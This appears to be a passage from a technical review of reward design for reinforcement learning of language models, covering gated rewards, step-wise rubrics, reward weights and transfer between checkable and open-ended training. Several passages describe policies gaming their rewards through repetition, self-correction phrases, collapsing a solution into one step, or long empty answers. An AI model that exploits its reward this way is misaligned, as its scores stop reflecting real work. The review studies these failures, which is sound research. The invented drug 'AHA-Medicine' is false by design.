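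Rewarding accuracy only when the format is valid ensures that wrong answers earn nothing. The strict extractor in the GSM8K experiment worked this way. However, this rule makes rewards scarce early in training. If a policy is right 40% of the time and independently uses the right format 10% of the time, only 4% of its rollouts earn the reward. About 72% of groups of eight would then contain no rewarded rollout, compared with less than 2% if the format were not required. A small format reward lets the policy learn the format first, but it also brings back the ±1 advantages in groups where every answer is wrong.

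A gate can also apply to only part of a response. *VeriLogic* (2026), a method for logic problems, scores several lines of reasoning separately. If the program can't parse one of them, that line gets no reward and its tokens are excluded from the update. An unreadable final answer gets no reward for correctness or for consistency with the reasoning.

The opposite gate rewards the easier goal only after the policy meets the harder one. Liu and colleagues first tried to weaken the length constraint on a 7-billion-parameter R1-Distill model by lowering the length reward's weight. Reducing it from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 had little effect on the share of overlong responses, and only a weight of 0.25 clearly weakened the constraint. They then rewarded short responses only if the answer was right.

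| Length reward | AIME accuracy, GRPO | AIME accuracy, GDPO | Overlong responses, GRPO | Overlong responses, GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For any short response | 50.2% | 53.1% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| Only if the answer is right | 53.3% | 57.7% | 29.2% | 12.3% |

The untrained model scored 55.4%, with 85.6% of its responses over the limit. Only GDPO with the gate improved on that accuracy. The AIME test is small, but under GDPO the gate also raised or maintained accuracy on four of the five benchmarks and lowered it slightly on Minerva.

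The same gate would keep the format reward from influencing groups in which every answer is wrong. It suits a policy that already gives readable answers to some questions, because a policy that never gives one can't earn either reward.

### Adding a rubric to an accuracy reward

A rubric can give credit for sound work in a solution with a wrong answer and deduct it for mistakes in one with a right answer. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had a judge assess each step in 1,000 solutions by Qwen3-8B. The judge found that 18.2% of the steps in solutions with a right answer were wrong, while 49.9% of the steps in solutions with a wrong answer were right. An accuracy reward would reinforce those wrong steps and discourage those right ones.

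Their method combines the rewards at the level of individual steps:

1. The policy writes numbered steps, and a judge assigns each rubric criterion to the step it concerns.
2. The software adds up the credits and penalties for each step, then normalises these scores across the rollouts, comparing step 2 with step 2, for instance.
3. It separately normalises a base reward made up of 90% accuracy and 10% format.
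4. Every token gets the base advantage plus the rubric score of its own step.

The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks. DAPO is the GRPO variant that replaces groups with identical rewards.

| Training of Qwen3-8B | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 53.40% |
| Accuracy reward with DAPO | 67.26% |
| One rubric score for the whole response | 68.96% |
| Step-wise rubric, merged with the base reward before normalisation | 72.06% |
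| Step-wise rubric, normalised separately | 72.53% |
| Step-wise rubric, without normalising steps across rollouts | 56.76% |

Normalising the rubric and base rewards separately added only 0.47 points, which could be chance. Giving each step its own credit seems to matter more, though the policy also had to write in numbered steps. Without numbered steps, the method scored 67.85%, little better than DAPO. Normalising each step across rollouts was essential because, without it, credit that all the rollouts shared no longer cancelled out, and the model eventually put its whole solution into a single step.

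Even when the rubric is kept out of the base reward's average, a response can raise its overall advantage by exploiting the rubric, because the rubric score is still part of the advantage. If only one of eight rollouts earns rubric credit on a step, that step gets +2.65, which outweighs the −1 for a wrong answer in a group where half the answers are correct. Xie and colleagues' claim that keeping the rubric out of the average prevents this exploitation is therefore too strong.

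The step-wise method reduced one form of exploitation, excessive repetition or self-correction. On AIME 2025, 26.5% of responses from the model trained with this method contained it, compared with 48.1% from the model trained with a single rubric score. But the step-wise model still used an average of 14.8 self-correction phrases per response, compared with 0.9 for the untrained model.

Accuracy and format can also be criteria within the rubric. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* takes this approach, using programs to check some criteria and a judge for the rest. The model that writes the rubric can choose only from programs suited to the task, such as text matching for reading words in an image. This makes the checks more reliable, but the total reward is still a weighted sum, and GRPO can still cancel a criterion's weight.

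POW3R, a method from Scale Labs, addresses this by adjusting the weights during training to give more influence to the criteria on which rollouts currently score differently. It keeps the human weights as the overall objective. Yang, Guo and colleagues found that a similar change slightly lowered their model's score, and suspected that such criteria can also be the easiest to exploit.

When different questions need different rewards, developers can avoid much of the problem of combining them. In *Vero*, Sarch, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained vision-language models on 600,000 examples from six kinds of task, using a reward suited to each task. GRPO compares only answers to the same question, so it never compares a reward for locating an object with a reward for a caption. Five starting models gained 2.9 to 5.4 points on average across 30 benchmarks, though these gains reflect the whole training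 recipe, including data selection.

### Do rewards for reasoning steps help small models?

*Rubric as Reward*, a 2026 workshop paper, compared five reward conditions on logic problems using Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. Its rubric had five criteria. Programs checked the answer, the format and the validity of each step, using Z3, a solver that can test whether a statement follows from others. The other two, use of the premises and completeness of the reasoning, required judgement.

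The rubric of machine-checked criteria gave the highest accuracy, 51.8%, 6.6 points above the baseline. That difference is about 11 of the 166 test questions, and each score has a standard error of nearly 4 points. Training improved scores on the machine-checked criteria but made the reasoning worse on the judged ones. Models with nearly the same accuracy differed considerably in the quality of their reasoning, so measuring accuracy alone would have missed this decline.

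The paper also reports that separate criteria worked better than a single composite of the same checks. GRPO uses one reward per rollout either way, so the improvement presumably came from different weights or more partial credit rather than from the separation itself.

*Logic-Verified GRPO* used the same model and the same two sources of logic problems, and gave partial credit for each step that Z3 could verify. Both this step reward and an accuracy-only reward raised overall accuracy by 8 to 10 points. Their results differed on questions whose correct answer was "Unknown", meaning that the premises neither prove nor disprove the conclusion. Accuracy on these questions was 41.7% before training, 55.6% with the step reward and 38.9% with the accuracy-only reward. These percentages would fit a set of only 36 questions, in which case the two trained models differed by six correct answers.

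Palandye, Glick and Kaul ran a larger test of step rewards in *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (July 2026). They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on GSM8K with five rollouts per question. The step reward was the share of the model's steps that matched calculations in the reference solution, with a penalty for using too many steps.

| Weight on steps | Weight on final answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 63.73% |
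| 0.9 | 0.1 | 61.10% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 57.40% |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 49.30% |
| 0 | 1 | 53.75% |

The 10-point gap between the two pure rewards is too large to be explained by which 1,319 questions were in the test set, but each result comes from a single training run. The step reward probably also rewarded right answers, because the last calculation in a GSM8K solution usually produces the final answer. Its main advantage may therefore have been that it gave partial credit.

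Adding 10% step reward lowered accuracy by 4.45 points compared with rewarding the final answer alone. Palandye and colleagues suggest that the signals conflict. Also, when every final answer in a group is wrong, the step reward determines the advantages, and its weight of 0.1 doesn't shrink them. The same happens with a format reward. But this can't fully explain the drop, because the step reward worked best on its own. The drop may also reflect variation between runs.

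The step reward didn't make the reasoning more coherent. On 45 questions, 22% of the step-reward model's solutions were logically valid, compared with 40% for the final-answer model and 60% for the model with weights of 0.9 and 0.1. The step-reward model also wrote longer solutions, sometimes with duplicate steps. The sample is small, but this result contradicts the paper's broader conclusion that step rewards improve the reasoning itself.

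*SCRIBE* (2026) found a different best balance for Qwen3-4B-Instruct. With 30% of the weight on intermediate work and 70% on the outcome, the model scored 95.8% on MATH500 and 51.3% on a tool-calling benchmark. With 70% on intermediate work, it scored 82.7% and 29.9%. The models, tasks and step rewards all differ from those of Palandye and colleagues, so neither result establishes a weight that works well in general.

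### Simple or complex rewards?

*Shaping Reasoning Through Rewards*, Pradipta's bachelor's thesis at the University of Groningen, compared three reward combinations on Qwen2.5-1.5B. Each model was trained on 1,000 GSM8K problems, with six rollouts per problem. All three combinations set the whole reward to zero if the format was wrong. The accuracy figures are averages over five training runs, measured on about 1,300 problems.

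| Reward | Weights | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and format | 0.8, 0.2 | 48.4% |
| Accuracy, format, length and lack of repetition | 0.8, 0.05, 0.1, 0.05 | 22.8% |
| The same four, plus words such as "first" and "next" | 0.7, 0.05, 0.1, 0.05, 0.1 | 29.9% |

The repeated runs make the advantage of the first combination fairly convincing. Pradipta concludes that simpler rewards work better, but the length reward is a more likely cause than the number of rewards. Three of the five runs with the second combination collapsed, as the models learned to write long responses with little content. The third combination did better than the second despite having one more reward.

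The length reward increased with length up to 500 tokens, for both right and wrong answers. After weighting, extra length added at most 0.08 to the reward for a wrong answer, compared with 0.8 for getting the answer right. But if every answer in a group was wrong and well formed, the rollouts' rewards could differ only by length and repetition, and normalisation would have made those small differences count as much as differences in accuracy. This would explain how such a small bonus could cause so much damage, although Pradipta didn't test it.

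Pradipta's thesis doesn't contradict the gains from machine-checked steps in logic, because those rewards measured whether the reasoning was valid, while the thesis's rewards measured its length and wording. The model with the simplest reward used step-by-step markers in 64.9% of its responses, even though it wasn't rewarded for them.

In *GRPO Training Dynamics for Small Language Models*, Ghosh, Bhargava and colleagues (2026) used more elaborate sums of rewards to train three models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, with two random seeds. They tested the models on benchmarks other than the training data and counted improvements across combinations of model, group size, benchmark and scoring measure.

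| Training task | Reward for a correct answer | Maximum from all other rewards | Results better than the untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 2.0 | 1.7 | 58 of 72 |
| Multiple-choice science | 2.0 | 1.5 | 28 of 72 |
| Code | 1.0 | 2.1 | 17 of 36 |

A wrong answer could earn nearly half the full reward in mathematics and about two thirds in code. This may be why the 7-billion-parameter model earned the highest reward on GSM8K while the 1.5-billion-parameter model had the highest accuracy. But the balance of rewards doesn't explain the differences between tasks, because multiple-choice training put the largest share of the reward on correctness and had the lowest rate of improvement. The counts also don't distinguish small changes from large ones, and some of the tests had only 30 questions.

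Ghosh and colleagues then doubled the correctness reward for code when training Nemotron-4B, a 4-billion-parameter NVIDIA model. Its first-attempt success rate rose by 0.2 to 0.7 points on three benchmarks, too little to distinguish from chance. An earlier change, training only the first and last two layers, had a much larger effect, raising the model's score on APPS, a set of programming problems, from 6.3% to 10.1%. The model had scored 8.8% before any training.

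## Does training on checkable tasks improve open-ended answers, and the reverse?

If training on mathematics also made a model better at giving advice, developers could rely more on checkable rewards, which take little compute, and less on judges that a policy may learn to exploit. Most experiments can't show whether this happens, because they change the prompts and the reward together. They compare a model trained on mathematics problems, with a program checking its answers, to one trained on everyday requests, with a judge or reward model scoring its answers. If the second model gives better advice, the cause could be the training requests, the reward, or both.

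### Separating the prompts from the reward

In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) varied the source of the prompts and the type of reward separately. Each run trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a pretrained model with 4 billion parameters, on 5,000 prompts for 15 passes. The prompts were competition mathematics problems, web questions on many subjects (mostly science), and open-ended chat requests. For the mathematics and web questions, the researchers compared a checker with a reward model of 8 billion parameters that never saw the reference answers. Only the reward model could score responses to the chat requests, which have no reference answers.

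The table gives scores in percent. The AIME score is the average over the 2024, 2025 and 2026 exams, and HumanEval is a set of 164 programming problems. The last two columns give win rates against versions of GPT-4 on open-ended requests, as judged by Qwen2-72B-Instruct. AlpacaEval 2 adjusts its win rate for response length.

| Training prompts | Reward | MATH500 | AIME | HumanEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
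|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | – | 71.6 | 7.7 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics | Checker | 79.8 | 14.3 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8 | 12.5 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Web questions | Checker | 77.6 | 12.1 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Web questions | Reward model | 78.6 | 11.4 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |
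| Half mathematics, half chat | Reward model for both | 78.6 | 12.9 | 81.1 | 54.0 | 76.6 |
| Half mathematics, half chat | Checker for mathematics, reward model for chat | 81.0 | 14.1 | 81.7 | 46.5 | 76.3 |

The choice of prompts and reward made little difference on the mathematics and programming tests. On MATH500, training on chat prompts came within three problems of training on mathematics prompts, although only 4.4% of the chat prompts were about mathematics or statistics. Training with the checker gave slightly better results on AIME, the hardest of these tests.

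Open-ended quality depended on both the reward and the training questions. Replacing the checker with the reward model added only 4.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 when the model trained on mathematics, but 12.7 points when it trained on web questions. Responses to a competition problem differ little in quality apart from the final answer, so the reward model may add little useful signal beyond the checker's. Training on more checkable questions doesn't seem to help. General-Reasoner-4B, trained from the same base model with a checker on 46 times as many web questions, scored 30.3% on AlpacaEval 2.

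These results may not carry over to GRPO with rubrics. Yin and colleagues trained with PPO, which uses a value model instead of group comparisons, and their rewards came from a preference-trained reward model instead of a rubric. A language model scored the open-ended tests, and its scores may favor some of the same qualities as the reward model's.

When Yin and colleagues replaced the judge with Gemini 3.8 Flash, the three models they retested stayed in the same order, but the gaps shrank. The lead of chat training over mathematics training with a checker fell from 31.3 to 13.0 points on AlpacaEval 2 and from 15.2 to 7.7 on Arena-Hard. The lead also depends on when training stops, and was only 15.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 after 10 passes through the prompts.

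Training with reward models of 3 and 4 billion parameters gave lower AlpacaEval 2 scores (54.0% and 53.5%) than training with the larger one, but slightly higher Arena-Hard scores. All three reward models came from the same family and were trained on the same preference data, so this comparison doesn't test a different standard for what makes a good response.

### Learning to answer at all

Training on mathematics with a checker raised the base model's AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 4.3% to 29.9%. Much of this gain probably came from the model learning to finish its responses. On Arena-Hard, 25.6% of the base model's responses ran to the 4,096-token limit, compared with 3.2% after training.

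The same training helped a model that could already hold a conversation much less. Yin and colleagues repeated four of the runs on Qwen3-8B-Base, another pretrained model, and on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained to follow instructions. The table leaves out the runs on web questions.

| Starting model | Training | MATH500 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base | None | 68.4 | 14.2 | 45.6 |
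| Qwen3-8B-Base | Mathematics, checker | 82.4 | 35.6 | 69.0 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Mathematics, reward model | 79.8 | 39.1 | 74.7 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Chat, reward model | 81.0 | 63.6 | 85.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | None | 43.6 | 20.8 | 26.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Mathematics, checker | 46.8 | 23.3 | 27.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Mathematics, reward model | 47.8 | 29.9 | 31.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Chat, reward model | 47.2 | 35.1 | 45.9 |

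Training the Llama model on mathematics with a checker barely changed either of its open-ended scores, but training it on chat improved its mathematics about as much as training on mathematics did.

Training with checkable rewards can make open-ended answers worse. In *QUBRIC*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) took a supervised fine-tuned Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion parameters and trained it on formatting constraints that a program could verify. Its score on IFEval, which tests such constraints, rose from 84.0% to 89.4%, but its Arena-Hard score fell from 71.0% to 63.8% on difficult prompts and from 51.6% to 42.5% on creative writing. Because the reward ignored the content of the responses, this result is weaker evidence about mathematics training.

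### Did the mathematics itself improve?

A chat-trained model might also score higher on mathematics only because it states its answers more clearly. To check this, Yin and colleagues sorted the wrong MATH500 responses into reasoning errors and format errors, where the reasoning was right but the answer was badly formatted. A language model classified the responses first, and the researchers then applied fixed rules and inspected the remaining format errors by hand.

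Format errors fell from 1.8% of responses in the base model to 0.6% after mathematics training with a checker and 0.8% after chat training. Reasoning errors fell from 26.6% to 19.6% and 20.0%, respectively. The drop in format errors therefore accounts for only about 1 point of each gain.

Yin and colleagues conclude that the models reason better, but their category of reasoning errors includes responses that keep repeating the same text or merely restate the problem. Training could reduce these failures without improving the model's mathematics, and the researchers don't count them separately.

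Formatting probably matters more for the programming gains. After one pass through the prompts, HumanEval scores ranged from 7.3% for the model trained on mathematics with a checker to 73.2% for the one trained on mathematics with the reward model. By the fifth pass, both scored near 80%. Yin and colleagues attribute the early scores mostly to how quickly each model learned the response format. Before training, the 8-billion-parameter model also scored only 32.9%, while the 4-billion-parameter model scored 58.5%, a gap that is hard to explain by programming ability.

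### Are the open-ended gains just longer answers?

Reward models often favour long responses, and chat training lengthened the 4-billion-parameter model's answers. The median AlpacaEval response rose from 668 tokens in the base model to 729 after chat training, while the median for the models trained with a checker was about 435. On MATH500, every trained model's median was between 433 and 557 tokens.

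Length explains only a small part of the improvement. Adjusting for length lowered chat training's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 68.8% to 61.2%. On Arena-Hard, correcting for length and formatting reduced chat training's lead over mathematics training with a checker from 15.2 to 14.2 points. These corrections can't remove the effect of every stylistic preference that the judge and reward model share.

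The result also depends on controlling response length during training. When Zhang, Feng and colleagues trained their 32-billion-parameter model with a reward model, its responses grew beyond the benchmarks' length limits and its score on Arena-Hard's difficult prompts fell to 25.8%. With a length penalty, the score was 71.4%, about the same as before the training. Yin and colleagues limited training responses to 3,072 tokens, which may have prevented a similar drop.

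### Mixing the two kinds of task

A developer can train on both kinds of prompt. Replacing half the mathematics prompts with chat requests, and scoring both with the reward model, raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 34.3% to 54.0% and barely changed the MATH500 score.

Using the checker for the mathematics half seemed to raise mathematics scores slightly and lower conversation scores. The mathematics gain may be chance, because a second run with the reward model for both halves scored 80.6% on MATH500 and 14.4% on AIME, about the same as the run with the checker. The drop on AlpacaEval 2 is more convincing, because the run with the checker scored 46.5%, while the two runs without it scored 52.5% and 54.0%.

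Part of that loss could come from how the two rewards were scaled. Yin and colleagues divided the reward model's scores by 20 to bring them closer to the checker's and don't report trying other values. GRPO normalises rewards separately for each prompt, so it would largely avoid this problem.

They also trained the model in two stages, with 5,000 prompts in each.

| First stage | Second stage | MATH500 | AIME | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
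|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, checker | Chat, reward model | 83.2 | 14.7 | 48.8 | 80.3 |
| Web questions, checker | Chat, reward model | 80.0 | 14.2 | 50.1 | 81.6 |
| Chat, reward model | Mathematics, checker | 80.4 | 13.2 | 52.2 | 80.2 |
| Chat, reward model | Web questions, checker | 79.6 | 12.2 | 60.4 | 78.7 |

Training on mathematics first and then on web questions gave the highest MATH500 score of any 4-billion-parameter run, though two-stage runs also involve twice as much training. Finishing with mathematics lowered the AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 61.2% to 52.2%, while finishing with web questions barely changed it. The better order differs between the two open-ended tests, so neither order is clearly better for conversation.

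### Rubric rewards in the same role

The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* reports that checkable rewards for closed questions and rubric rewards for open ones work better together than either alone. This finding comes from an experiment by Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) in *Improving Data and Reward Design for Scientific Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base on 50,000 worked responses and then trained it with GRPO on science questions. GPQA-General, one of their two tests, consists of GPQA-Diamond questions rewritten without answer options.

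| Training | Questions | GPQA-Diamond | GPQA-General |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (fine-tuned model) | – | 47.5% | 16.3% |
| Checkable questions | 100,000 | 52.4% | 20.8% |
| Free-text questions with rubrics | 100,000 | 50.8% | 23.6% |
| Both | 153,000 | 54.2% | 24.9% |

Each kind of training helped most on the test that resembled it, and each also improved the other test. The advantage of combining them is less certain, because the combined run used 50% more questions and beat the better single-reward run by only 1.8 points on one test and 1.3 on the other, or about three questions on each. The paper also reports two GPQA-General scores for what appears to be the same fine-tuned model, 16.3% in this comparison and 24.6% in another.

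"Open-ended" here refers only to free-text questions with reference answers. The rubric reward included a check of the final answer with a weight of 4, compared with at most 1 for any other criterion. The experiment therefore shows transfer between two forms of science question, but provides little evidence about advice or creative writing.

In *HuatuoGPT-3*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B-Base on multiple-choice medical questions with an accuracy reward, on open-ended clinical tasks with rubrics, or on both. Medbullets is a set of exam-style questions with five answer options each.

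| Training | Questions | HealthBench | Medbullets | MMLU-Pro, medical | MedXpertQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22.1% | 30.7% | 41.2% | 11.7% |
| Multiple-choice, accuracy reward | 10,000 | 24.2% | 64.5% | 80.5% | 24.8% |
| Open-ended, rubric reward | 10,000 | 63.7% | 44.8% | 67.0% | 12.5% |
| Both | 20,000 | 65.4% | 64.0% | 81.2% | 24.9% |

Multiple-choice training hardly improved open-ended answers. Rubric training helped more with multiple-choice questions, producing about two thirds of the multiple-choice run's gain on MMLU-Pro and two fifths on Medbullets, but almost none on the expert-level MedXpertQA. Training on both kept nearly all the benefit of each. The combined run had a small lead on HealthBench, which could be due to its larger training set.

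This experiment changes both the prompts and the reward, so we can't tell which limited the transfer. The multiple-choice prompts also included an instruction to give only the chosen option. That may have taught the model to answer briefly, which HealthBench's detailed criteria would penalise. GPT-4.1 both graded HealthBench and labelled the rubric judge's training examples, which favours the runs with rubrics.

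In the *QUBRIC* experiments, whether rubrics helped depended on the training prompts. Training with rubrics on the original chat requests lowered the 32-billion-parameter model's score on difficult Arena-Hard prompts from 71.0% to 68.6%. Zhang, Feng and colleagues then rewrote the requests as specific scenarios, where a good answer has to make one or two particular points, and wrote new rubrics for them. Training on these raised the score to 76.5%.

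Training on the rewritten requests also raised the score on MuSR, which tests multi-step reasoning about stories using questions with fixed answers, from 64.5% to 68.8%. Training on mathematics with a checker and a length penalty reached only 65.5%. Each result comes from one run, and the prompts and rubrics again changed together.

### New ability or better use of an old one?

Repeated attempts can show whether training enabled the model to solve new problems or only made it more reliable on problems it could already solve. Yin and colleagues gave their models 32 attempts at each of the 90 AIME problems.

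| Model | Average success per attempt | Problems solved at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 7.7% | 30 |
| Mathematics, checker | 14.3% | 35 |
| Chat, reward model | 11.7% | 33 |

Training improved the model's reliability far more than it increased the number of problems the model could solve at least once. The 2026 exam was the only one of the three held after Qwen3's release, so the model can't have memorised its problems. On that exam, the base model solved 11 of the 30 problems at least once, compared with nine after mathematics training and eight after chat training. These differences are small, but they show no sign of new ability.

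The speed of the improvement supports the same conclusion. With only 1,000 chat prompts and 15 rounds of training, the MATH500 score had already risen from 71.6% to 76.4%, and HumanEval had reached 83.5%. A few dozen mathematics prompts are unlikely to have taught the model much new mathematics. Yin and colleagues suggest that the reward model gives sound reasoning higher scores, which would let it reinforce methods the base model could already use. A run with random rewards would have tested how much of the improvement depends on the reward model's scores, since uninformative rewards have also raised the mathematics scores of Qwen models.

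The open-ended gains are harder to interpret, because the model could have been learning to give better answers or learning the style that judges prefer. The AlpacaEval 2 win rate rose from 34.8% with 1,000 chat prompts to 46.4% with 3,000 and 61.2% with 5,000, though training on the larger sets also involved more updates.

Bhattarai and colleagues trained a Llama model with rubrics, and it improved most on GPQA. They expect rubrics to transfer habits such as precision and step-by-step justification, not facts. They didn't test how often the model could already solve the same problems in repeated attempts before rubric training.

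The limit is easier to demonstrate for facts. Chen, Xie and colleagues invented a drug called AHA-Medicine and rewarded a model for naming it as the most powerful medicine of 2026. Ordinary reinforcement learning failed because the model never produced the name, so it was never rewarded. When the researchers added a response containing the name to the group and strengthened the updates for that response's improbable words, the model learned the answer in seven steps. Their main medical runs also used responses from a stronger model, so some of the knowledge behind those gains may have come from that model. A model trained on both kinds of medical question scored 64.0% on Medbullets with these responses and 48.1% without them.
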